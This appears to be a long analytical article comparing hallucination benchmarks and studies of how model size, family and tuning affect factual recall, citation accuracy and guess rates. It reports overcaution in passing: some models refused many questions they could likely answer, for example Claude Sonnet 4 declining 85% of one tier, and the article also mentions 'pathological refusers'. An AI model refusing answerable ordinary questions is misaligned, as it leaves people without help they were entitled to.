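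The order of the models here is more reliable than the rates. Human checkers in the original FActScore study found about 42% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies unsupported, while HALoGEN (Ravichander et al.) reported 17% for GPT-3.5. HALoGEN used a later version of the model and an automatic grader, and either could explain the difference.

The ranking reverses for the packages that models import in their Python programs. Mistral 7B's average rate of invented packages, 2%, is the lowest of any model that regularly wrote usable programs, but it imported only 802 packages in total, compared with 1,402 for GPT-3.5 and 1,552 for Mixtral. Across all imports, 4% of Mistral 7B's packages were invented, compared with 7% for GPT-3.5 and 8% for Mixtral. Mistral 7B's published average is probably lower than its pooled rate because programs without imports count as error-free. Alpaca 7B scored 0%,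 but it made only 29 imports across more than a thousand prompts.

One of the impossible meetings in the prompts is between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. A model may well have both men's dates stored and still invent the meeting, so whether it accepts the premise depends heavily on how readily it contradicts the user. Mistral 7B described such meetings in 68% of cases, whereas Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model of the same size, did so in four of about 1,500 cases. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining may explain why the Llama and GPT models reject these prompts so often.

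A model that rejects one kind of false premise does not necessarily reject another. One task asked for impossible lists, such as three planets whose names end in "a", to which Llama 3 70B replied "Alba; Neptuna; Pluta". Mistral 7B declined more of these prompts than any other model, including GPT-4. When asked for references to support false claims, GPT-3.5 complied with two thirds of the requests and invented 62% of the titles it gave, compared with 59% for Mixtral.

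The yes-or-no questions measure how models tend to answer more than what they know. They ask whether a number is prime, whether any senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The correct answer is always yes for the primes and always no for the other two kinds, which make up two thirds of the set. A program that always answered no, without explanation, would have an error rate of about 33%. All 14 models had higher error rates. RedPajama 3B, the smallest model, had the lowest at 39%, while GPT-4's was 86%.

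#### Models that graded their relatives

According to the main text of the HALoGEN paper, GPT-3.5 split the summaries and simplified texts into facts and judged whether the source supported each one. GPT-3.5 was also one of the models tested, and it tied for first place on summaries and came second on simplified texts. An appendix gives Llama 3.1 70B as an example of the judge, with GPT-3.5 still splitting the texts. If Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, it was closely related to another tested model, Llama 3 70B, which also tied for first on summaries.

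The gaps on these two tasks are also too small for the grader to measure reliably. In the paper's own check, the grader disagreed with people on 8% to 9% of units, while the four models in the table had error rates between 2% and 10%. A slight bias towards one model's phrasing could change their order. Llama 2 70B, which graded the impossible meetings, agreed with people less often, but a difference between 4% and 68% would remain even with considerable grading error.

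#### Averages, openness and size

Ravichander and colleagues call GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the clear winners over the open models. The two GPT models have a substantial lead in average utility on the three tasks where a model should refuse. On the six tasks where it should answer, both average 0.70 and Mixtral averages 0.68, and nearly all of that difference comes from biographies. Without biographies, all three models average between 0.67 and 0.68.

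Ravichander and colleagues also found that larger Llama models generally made fewer errors on four of the six answering tasks, but found no similar trend on the refusal tasks. On biographies, Llama 2's error rate was 51% at both 7B and 13B and 34% at 70B. However, the 70B model answered only 65% of the prompts, compared with 95% and 100% for the smaller two, and had the lowest utility score of the three. Its error rate may have been lower because it had learned more facts, or because it did not answer prompts about the people it had learned least about.

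### One base model, three tunings

DefAn and HALoGEN both compare finished models, which differ in both pretraining and tuning. On the Hallucinations Leaderboard, Hong and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of tuning because they tested tuned models alongside their base models. They averaged the results of six tasks into a factuality score and those of nine others into a faithfulness score, where higher is better on both.

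| Model | Factuality | Change from base | Faithfulness | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | 55.41 | | 38.62 | |
| Mistral-Instruct 0.1 | 50.74 | −4.7 | 43.26 | +4.6 |
| Zephyr | 55.11 | −0.3 | 36.14 | −2.5 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 57.41 | +2.0 | 43.88 | +5.3 |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 40.12 | | 37.94 | |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 42.48 | +2.4 | 38.69 | +0.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 51.42 | +11.3 | 37.13 | −0.8 |

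Mistral-Instruct, Zephyr and OpenHermes share a base model, so the differences between them must come from tuning or from how the test handles their replies. Tuning lowered the factuality score in one case, raised it in another and barely changed it for Zephyr. These results show no general effect of tuning on factual accuracy.

A change of a few points is also hard to interpret, because the score averages six factuality tasks of different kinds. Three are closed-book question sets, where a model has to produce an answer and can score close to zero. In the other three, it only has to label statements as true or false or favor the true answers in a list, and random guessing can earn around half the marks on some of these. The average can therefore rise when a model gets better at choosing labels but recalls fewer facts.

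Something similar happened when Meta tuned Llama 2 7B for chat. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues report results for two of the six tasks, averaged over several wordings of the prompt. After the tuning, the model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a closed-book set, fell from 27% to 23%. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, rose from 39% to 45%. Both changes were much larger than the variation between wordings, but the overall factuality score shows only a gain of 2.4 points.

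Hong and colleagues trace Mistral-Instruct's loss to question answering and to telling true statements from false ones. The average across six tasks fell by 4.7 points, or about 28 points in total, so some tasks must have fallen by much more than 4.7.

Hong and colleagues also conclude that tuned models are more faithful to a supplied text or instruction than their base models. Their results show this for five of the seven tuned models they list, but not for Zephyr or Vicuna. The scoring may partly explain these two exceptions. Two of the faithfulness tasks require an exact match with the reference answer, and two others measure how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. A model that adds explanations would lose points on all four even if everything it wrote were faithful. Zephyr's frequent format failures in DefAn make it plausible that it lost points this way, although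 the leaderboard often gave models a few worked examples, which may have kept replies shorter.

Differences between families were larger than most differences between tunings. Among base models of about seven billion parameters, the factuality score was 32.07 for Bloom, 40.12 for Llama 2, 41.74 for Falcon and 55.41 for Mistral. Size within a family mattered less. Bloom's score rose by 5.6 points between the 560-million and 7.1-billion-parameter models, and Llama 2's rose by 4.4 between 7B and 13B, which still left it 11 points behind Mistral 7B. The averaging problem applies to these scores too, but a 23-point gap between models of similar size shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to factuality scores when the families differ.

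### Possible explanations for Zephyr's result

Mistral's pretraining does not seem to explain Zephyr's poor result in DefAn. On the leaderboard, the Mistral base model had the highest factuality score of any base model tested at several sizes or tunings, and Zephyr scored almost as high. Zephyr also scored almost 13 points above Llama 2 7B Chat on the leaderboard, but in DefAn it had a higher average error rate than Llama 2 7B. The two tests rank the two families in opposite orders, and neither shows which order would hold for ordinary questions.

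DPO is another possible cause, since Zephyr went through it and Mistral-Instruct 0.1 did not. But on the leaderboard Zephyr lost 0.3 points of factuality, while Mistral-Instruct lost 4.7. The two models also differ in their supervised tuning data, so neither the leaderboard nor DefAn isolates the effect of DPO. A fair test would compare Zephyr before and after DPO, but Tunstall and colleagues made that comparison only on two tests of chat quality, where DPO helped.

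The final Zephyr scored 57.4 on TruthfulQA, compared with 56.3 for Mistral-Instruct and 44.9 for the 70B Llama 2 Chat. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 61.4, above Mistral-Instruct's 55.4 but below Llama 2 Chat's 69.8. Both tests were multiple-choice, so the length of a reply could not affect the scores. Choosing among given answers is easier than recalling one, so Zephyr could do well here and still fail on open questions. But these results do not suggest that it lost its knowledge in tuning.

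Open weights are the least convincing explanation, because publishing a model's parameters does not change its replies. Openness could matter indirectly if developers of open-weight models had smaller budgets or tuned their models less carefully. But Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both had open weights, and they behaved in opposite ways when asked about impossible meetings.

Zephyr's DefAn score probably reflects the limited knowledge of a small model, a tendency to answer at length, an extraction program that handles long replies less reliably, and questions that demand exact answers. How much each contributes is unknown. To measure this, someone could run the Mistral base model, Zephyr after its supervised stage and the final Zephyr on the same questions, then have people or a stronger grader read the full replies. Of these three models, DefAn tested only the final Zephyr.

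### When the compared models are out of date

These models are too old to guide a choice of model in late 2026. GPT-4o's average error on the five DefAn domains was 12%, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o is now old too. The published rates apply only to the versions and prompts tested, not to later models with the same brand name.

Outsiders can rerun a flawed test on Zephyr or Llama 2, but once a developer withdraws a proprietary model, they can only regrade its saved replies. DefAn includes the models' replies along with its questions. A researcher could therefore regrade both Zephyr and GPT-3.5 with a better answer extractor, even if GPT-3.5 is no longer available, and find out how much of Zephyr's error rate came from its formatting.

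Running new models on the old questions creates other problems. DefAn's public questions have been online since 2024, so later models may have trained on them, which is why the hidden set matters. Newer models' training data could also include the 2023 and 2024 university rankings, which appeared after GPT-3.5's cutoff. A model released in 2026 could therefore beat GPT-3.5's published score by a wide margin without being any less likely to invent an answer when it lacks the correct one.

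## How model size and training data affect what a model knows

In HALoGEN, GPT-3.5 got far more right about people's lives than Mistral 7B, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of that lead came from size. Two studies from 2026 used dozens of models to measure how factual knowledge grows with size. Both found that larger models have more factual knowledge, and that much of the additional knowledge is obscure. The studies seem to disagree about how much model family matters among models of the same size.

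### Why facts take up space

A model has to store some facts to get them right, such as the year a particular museum opened, because it can't work them out. Li (2026) calls these facts incompressible in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. In contrast, a model can multiply 17 by 23 without having seen the answer. The museum's opening year can still be compressed a little, because it almost certainly falls between 1500 and 2025. Picking one of those roughly 500 years takes about nine bits (nine yes-or-no choices).

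A counting argument gives the minimum number of parameters. Suppose a model has $W$ parameters and uses $b$ bits for each. It then has at most $2^{bW}$ different settings. If there are $K$ questions with $V$ possible answers each, there are $V^K$ ways the facts could turn out, and the model needs a different setting for each of them. Therefore

$$bW \ge K \log_2 V$$

A model needs at least twice as many parameters to store twice as many facts, however well it is trained. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) sets out the proof of this bound, which *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) credits to Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li.

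Researchers measure how much models store in practice by training them on facts about invented people. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure, in which a program draws each person's attributes at random and writes them up as a short biography. After training a model on many biographies, the experimenters calculate how many bits it has retained and divide by its number of parameters. Each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name, and the model cannot infer any of it because the attributes are random.

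Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues used a different method in 2025 and estimated about 3.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model could hold 14 billion bits, enough to store the facts about nearly 300 million of the invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's training data.

That is an upper limit under ideal training, and no model uses all its parameters to store facts. Ordinary text also repeats some facts thousands of times and others hardly at all. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would require about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes over the data.

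### Common facts and rare ones

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2023 papers on how a model's knowledge of a subject depends on how common the subject is. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that mention the person or thing the question is about. Mallen and colleagues found that models answer reliably from memory only about popular subjects.

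Li's results suggest that how often a particular fact appears matters more than how famous its subject is. Among well-known places and institutions, models got names right 73% of the time but founding years only 47%. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge without giving the year it opened. Models' accuracy on founding years was also about 20 percentage points higher for journals than their prominence would predict, and 31 points lower for towns. Li's explanation is that citations constantly repeat the details of journals, while a town's founding date usually appears in just one section of its Wikipedia page.

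Li found something similar for 345 computer scientists. Citation counts explained only about a third of the differences in how many models recognized them. Every model recognized Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 citations in the database Li used, probably because many web pages discuss FlashAttention, the software technique Dao developed. Researchers with common East Asian names did about half as well as those with unusual names and similar citation counts.

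Li and Smith and colleagues, in separate studies, give indirect evidence on frequency, because neither team counted how often a fact appeared in a model's training text or changed that number to test the effect.

### Ten references on each of 24 topics

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They measured a topic's frequency by counting the works on it in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The count was 8.6 million for energy and 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas.

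A program called SourceVerify looked up each reference in several databases and compared five fields. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) have a weight of 0.25 each, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. A matching field counts as +1, a field the program cannot confirm as 0 and a contradicted field as −1, with part marks for partial matches. Missing fields drop out of the average, and a negative total becomes zero. A reference with the right title and authors, the wrong year, an unconfirmed venue and no identifier would therefore score

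$$\frac{0.25 + 0.20 - 0.15 + 0}{0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15} = 0.40$$

Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic, and the product of the two scores is the reference's quality.

Because Smith co-founded SourceVerify, the other four authors checked 288 of the references. SourceVerify's verdicts matched theirs 94.4% of the time, and it never accepted an invented reference. All 17 disagreements involved real papers that were cited with at least one mistake and that SourceVerify failed to confirm.

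#### The formula

Smith and colleagues fitted one formula to 16 dense models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ again maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The fitted values are $\alpha = 1.48$, $\beta = 0.46$ and $\gamma = -5.19$. For voter turnout, with about 10,000 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.12 at 8 billion parameters, 0.37 at 80 billion and 0.72 at 800 billion. Because $\alpha$ is about 3.2 times $\beta$, a tenfold increase in model size has the same effect as a roughly 1,600-fold increase in the number of works.

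The proposed explanation treats recall as picking out a signal from noise. A model represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It learns far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. When the model retrieves one concept, it also picks up faint traces of the others. Two random directions in a space of $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so this interference is weaker in a larger model. Concepts that appeared often in training have a stronger signal, $s$, and the model recalls a concept when

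$$s > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The formula uses logarithms because concept frequencies roughly follow a power law. In OpenAlex, the $k$-th most common concept has a frequency roughly proportional to $k^{-1.23}$. If signal strength and the number of usable dimensions also follow power laws, then the share of concepts above the threshold is a power of $P$ times a power of $S$, and its logarithm is a sum like the one in the formula. Smith and colleagues chose $\sigma$ for convenience, to keep the score between 0 and 1. They say that the theory motivates the formula but does not prove it, and that they cannot test each power law separately with their data.

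The theory predicts that larger models will recall less famous papers, and they did. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B cited had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those cited by the 405B version.

The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models often named a real paper but got some of its details wrong.

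#### How well it fits

The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Each combination's score is based on at most ten references, so some of the remaining variance is due to chance. When each model's scores are averaged over all 24 topics, size alone explains 79% of the variance between models, and 74% to 94% within single families.

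In the Llama family, the slope is 0.224, so a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.22 to quality. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, so the formula predicts about 0.53 for a 70B model. The two 70B Llamas scored 0.61 and 0.45. Their average of 0.53 is very close to the prediction, but the formula does not account for the 0.16 difference between two models of the same size and family.

The other families have only three or four models each, so a single model can change their slopes considerably. Mistral's slope of 0.218 is close to Llama's, but without Mistral Medium 3.1, the slope between the remaining two models is only 0.08. Smith and colleagues list Medium 3.1, a proprietary model, at 250 billion parameters, but Li leaves its size blank, and Mistral AI did not disclose the size of its predecessor, Mistral Medium 3.

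The measure of frequency is also rough. It is the number of works in OpenAlex with the topic's wording in their title or abstract, which was 286,000 for political science and 1.2 million for climate change. Political scientists probably don't often name their discipline in an abstract, so the first number may be much too low. A topic with more works also has more acceptable answers. A model asked about energy can list the ten papers it recalls best out of millions, whereas few papers would be acceptable for rural school dropout. The coefficient $\beta$ therefore combines how often the material appeared in a model's training data with how many acceptable papers the model could choose from.

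Even the best model did badly on the rarest topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Calculating from their published coefficients gives about 33 trillion, which is about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. For facts this rare, they recommend letting the model look things up.

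### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li tested 201 models on 1,400 short questions, each with one right answer. Li divided the questions into seven difficulty tiers of 200 and later dropped 89 questions as ambiguous or wrong. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway. The hardest includes one about which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. About a quarter of the questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one work, colleague or institution connected with them.

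Six models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. For example, a question is in the third tier if Qwen 3 32B answered it correctly and the next smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did not. None of the six models could answer the questions in the seventh tier. A model's accuracy is its average score across the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals score zero, and naming only a scientist's field earns half a point.

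Li then fitted a straight line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.242 + 0.159 \log_{10} N$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, and each tenfold increase in $N$ adds about 16 points. The line predicts 37.9% for Mistral 7B, and the actual figure is 37.6%. The line explains 91% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.91$).

Part of this regularity follows from how Li built the test. The open-weight models that separate the tiers have 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, fairly even steps on a logarithmic scale. If every model answered all the questions in the tiers up to its own size and none in higher tiers, accuracy would rise by about 17 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, close to the 16 that Li found. Models from 19 developers fall near a line that mostly Qwen models defined, which is a more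 informative result.

The 91% figure also excludes some models that Li considered pathological refusers or damaged by later training. In a related analysis of 100 open-weight models, size explained 81.5%.

#### No detectable gain over time

That analysis examined whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. On many other tests, newer models clearly do better. According to one published trend, the "densing law", the capability that fits into a given number of parameters doubles about every 3.5 months. On Li's questions, this would mean a gain of 1.3 points a month at a fixed size. The actual gain among models released between September 2023 and June 2026 was 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33).

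Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, repeated this analysis on the first version of Li's data. They controlled for developer and model family and still found no gain near the predicted one.

A smaller gain remains possible, since the top of Li's interval is 4 points a year, about what a model would gain from being 80% larger. Newer models may also refuse more questions, which would lower their scores and hide some improvement. Still, much better reasoning alone is not a reason to expect a small model from 2026 to know many more rare facts than one from 2023.

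### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model can store facts in all its parameters, not just the active ones. Among Li's 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variance in accuracy, while active parameters explained 41%. Smith and colleagues also found that these models fit the general trend when their size was measured by total parameters.

Sturb and LawrenceC point out that Li's comparison exaggerates the difference in how well total and active parameters track accuracy. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to explain much of the variation in accuracy. In the first version of the data, predicting size from accuracy gave a typical error of 1.49-fold for total parameters and 1.69-fold for active ones, which is not a large gap.

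Individual models are better evidence that total size matters. Li's line predicts 51% accuracy for Mixtral 8x7B from its total size (47 billion parameters) and 42% from its active size (13 billion). Mixtral scored 53%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both have 17 billion active parameters, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick about 400 billion. Maverick scored 64% on Li's questions and 0.61 on references, while Scout scored 49% and 0.21. Li suspects that Scout refuses a lot, which could account for some of the gap on the questions. Refusals are less likely to explain the gap on references, because models were prompted to provide only the list.

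Studies disagree on whether a mixture of experts stores as much knowledge per parameter as a dense model. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1.4 bits per parameter for mixtures and 2 for dense models. Smith and colleagues' mixtures also did worse than their formula predicts from total size, but Li's mixtures did 2 to 4 points better than dense models of the same total size.

### Estimating the size of proprietary models

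Li's line can also be used to estimate the size of a typical open-weight model with the same accuracy as a given proprietary model. The 90% band runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

The sizes below for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Claude Sonnet models come from applying Li's line to the models' published accuracy. The other sizes are Li's.

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% band |
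|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7 to 6.9 trillion |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.6% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.5 trillion |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 245 billion | 77 to 784 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 49 billion | 15 to 157 billion |

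GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 25 points higher than Mistral 7B. This supports the idea that the early comparisons were between a small model and one with much more knowledge, but it doesn't establish how many parameters GPT-3.5 has.

Estimates of model size have changed a great deal with the scoring. Li's first version, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. It deducted a point for each wrong answer, and according to the paper, a tier's score could fall below zero. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code instead raised negative scores to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess a lot on hard questions, and it flattened the line relating accuracy to size. On a flatter line, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in size. When they removed this adjustment and 131 doubtful questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, a figure they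 don't consider reliable either.

In a reply, Li wrote that AI agents had produced the paper and its code in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of proprietary models. The revised version does not penalize wrong answers, so the adjustment no longer matters.

Another problem is that this scoring treats refusals as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Sonnet 4 probably declined many questions that it could have answered. The scores alone cannot prove this, but it is hard to believe that accuracy dropped because Anthropic replaced a model of a trillion parameters with one of 49 billion. The deduction for wrong answers can also change which model is estimated to be larger. With no deduction, GPT-4.1 is estimated to be four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7, but with two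 points off for each wrong answer, Opus 4.7 is estimated to be slightly larger.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose size is public, shows how far off an estimate can be. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but Li's line gives 2.2 trillion from its answers with thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer) and 181 billion from its answers without thinking. The other large open-weight models Li used have about one trillion parameters, so the highest estimates are extrapolations.

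### What the family adds at a fixed size

Size explains 91% of the variance between models in Li's data, which seems to leave little for differences between families to explain. It explains 79% in Smith and colleagues' data, where Llama models consistently scored above the general trend and Gemma and Qwen models scored below it.

Much of this disagreement comes from the range of model sizes in each study. Li's largest model has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with 405 times for Smith and colleagues' dense models. Size explains a larger share of the variance over a wider range, even if models of the same size differ just as much.

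Comparing the scatter directly removes this effect. In Smith and colleagues' published scores, a model's typical distance from the fitted line is equivalent to a 2.4-fold change in size. Li's 90% band implies a typical distance equivalent to about a twofold change. With Li's spread of sizes, Smith and colleagues' scatter would give an $R^2$ of about 0.87. Li removed outliers, which could explain much of the remaining gap.

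Li's own results also vary among small models. Between 7 and 9 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 34% for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 to 46% for Mistral AI's Ministral 8B. On Li's line, that 12-point gap corresponds to a more than fivefold difference in size. Within the Llama family, Llama 3 8B scored almost 5 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B.

The two studies also often disagree about which models do well for their size. The table shows models that appear in both.

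| Model | Parameters | Quality of references | Accuracy on Li's questions | Size implied by Li's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 0.32 | 39.2% | 9B |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 8B | 0.11 | 42.2% | 14B |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12B | 0.11 | 40.0% | 10B |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 0.22 | 46.5% | 25B |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 32B | 0.21 | 46.6% | 26B |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.61 | 52.2% | 58B |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 0.45 | 56.8% | 113B |
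| GPT-OSS 120B | 120B | 0.14 | 56.4% | 106B |

Llama 3.1 8B was about three times as good as Qwen3 8B at references but slightly worse on Li's questions. The two 70B Llama models also rank in opposite orders on the two tests. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, scored about as well on Li's questions as expected for its size, but its references were worse than those of an 8B Llama model.

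One possible reason is the subject matter of the training data. A family trained on more academic text would recall more references without knowing more about bridges and museums. Smith and colleagues suggest that Llama's advantage comes from cleaner or more relevant training data, but they could not test this because Meta has not released the data.

The tasks also differ. A reference needs several correct details, but the model chooses which papers to name, whereas Li's questions mostly need one fact about a subject the model did not choose. Smith and colleagues asked for ten references and gave no option to decline, while Li invited models to say if they did not know the answers to questions about scientists. A cautious model would therefore lose more points in Li's test. This may partly explain the largest contradiction between the studies. A Hermes model, tuned from Llama 3.1 405B, had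 the best references of any dense model, at 0.70, but in Li's test two Hermes models with 405 billion parameters did only as well as typical models of 22 and 58 billion.

On the Hallucinations Leaderboard, models with about seven billion parameters from different families differed by up to 23 points. That comparison included Bloom and Falcon, two older families that are absent from Li's table. Developers may since have begun using more similar amounts and kinds of training text, which would leave size as the main difference, but this is only a guess because the training data is undisclosed.

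Size matters most when choosing between models with very different parameter counts, such as 8 billion and 400 billion. If both models have 8 billion, or even if one has 8 billion and the other 20 billion, size is a poor guide, and it makes more sense to test both on the subject in question.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Both scaling studies measure what a model can produce when asked, which may be less than it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes between the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

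To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question about it. Each model replied eight times to each task, and the fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable replies to either task were right. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it passed four questions without the passage. For example, two differently worded questions asked where Oasis first played, and two asked who first played at the Boardwalk.

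According to the August 2026 announcement of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Rare facts were stored nearly as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall was much larger. Larger Gemma 3 models had stored many more of the facts, but recall failures remained common and made up a growing share of the errors as model size increased.

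These results qualify the storage account but don't refute it. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers probably train on in full, while many of Li's hardest questions are about subjects with far less written about them. The definitions also make it easier for a model to count as having stored a fact than as knowing it. Passing one of two tasks is enough to show storage, but a model must answer all four questions correctly to show knowledge, so one that gets three right counts as failing to recall the fact. The passage, typically about 100 words long, may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers.

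Both findings are consistent with the idea of signal and noise. A rare fact may leave a signal too weak for the model to detect from a question alone, while the familiar wording of the original passage strengthens it. If so, a larger model gets more answers right partly because it can retrieve facts that a smaller one has also stored. None of these studies measured how much of the gain comes from better retrieval.

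Thinking mainly helped models recall facts they had stored. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 15% of the facts they had not stored. This may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17 points from thinking in Li's test. But across Li's 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, the average gain was 2.3 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, a loss that Li attributes largely to more frequent refusals.

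## How model size affects guessing

A larger model usually knows more, so it faces fewer questions it can't answer. The share of all questions it answers wrongly also depends on its guess rate, which is how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer when it doesn't get a question right. A larger model might guess less if it is better at recognizing that it lacks a fact, but it might also guess more because it has more loosely related material from which to build a believable answer. Published results show no consistent effect of size on guess rate, and the studies that report a strong effect also vary something other than size or use a measure that exaggerates it.

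### Scores on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis plots the AA-Omniscience scores of open-weight models against their total parameters. In the early results, accuracy correlated strongly with size but the guess rate did not, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Jackson and colleagues noted, for example, that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its guess rate was only 51%, one of the lowest at the time. Two Nvidia models with only 9 and 49 billion parameters also had better net scores than far larger models.

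DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash allow a cleaner comparison, because one developer released both in the same generation. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than five times Flash's 284 billion. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported guess rates of 94% for Pro and 96% for Flash, so the larger model was hardly more likely to decline. Pro's net score was still 13 points higher (−10 against −23), mostly because it answered more questions correctly. The net scores and guess rates imply an accuracy of about 43% for Pro and 37% for Flash.

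In July, DeepSeek released a new version of Flash with the same number of parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy was still 37% but its guess rate had fallen by 11 points to 84%. The update therefore changed the guess rate far more than the difference in size between Flash and Pro did, probably because the new version was tuned differently.

Proprietary models are less useful for studying the effect of size because their developers rarely disclose it, although a company's cheaper models are presumably smaller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a guess rate of 88%. Anthropic's cheapest model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had a rate of 26%, compared with 48% for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus.

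The guess rate can also change a lot between generations. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and, like its predecessor, a guess rate of 88%. On version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis lists guess rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's net score of 54 implies an accuracy of about 59%, so Google cut the guess rate without apparent loss of knowledge. The questions and the grader had changed in the meantime, but those changes are unlikely to account for a fall of 77 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies a guess rate of about 69%.

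### The June 2026 dispute over size

*Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) uses AA-Omniscience scores to argue that very large models are less truthful. It contrasts guess rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.5 with 28% for GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It proposes that a model trained on huge amounts of factual text learns to always have an answer. The essay calls this proven but cites no study.

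Its other evidence was a single programming request with contradictory requirements. V4 Pro spent almost four minutes on it and wrote code that could not work, while GLM-5.2 pointed out the contradiction after 12 seconds. Because this is only one prompt and the models come from different developers, the result could have many causes besides size.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 are exceptions in the essay's own figures. Both are probably very large, but their guess rates were 36% and 48%. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News added the strongest counterexample, V4 Flash, which is less than half the size of GLM-5.2 and had the highest guess rate of any model listed. The same commenter calculated the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 answered wrongly. The table adds the DeepSeek models, with their shares calculated in the same way.

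| Model | Total parameters | Guess rate | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April | 284 billion | 96% | 37% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July | 284 billion | 84% | 37% | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 28% | 25% | 21% |
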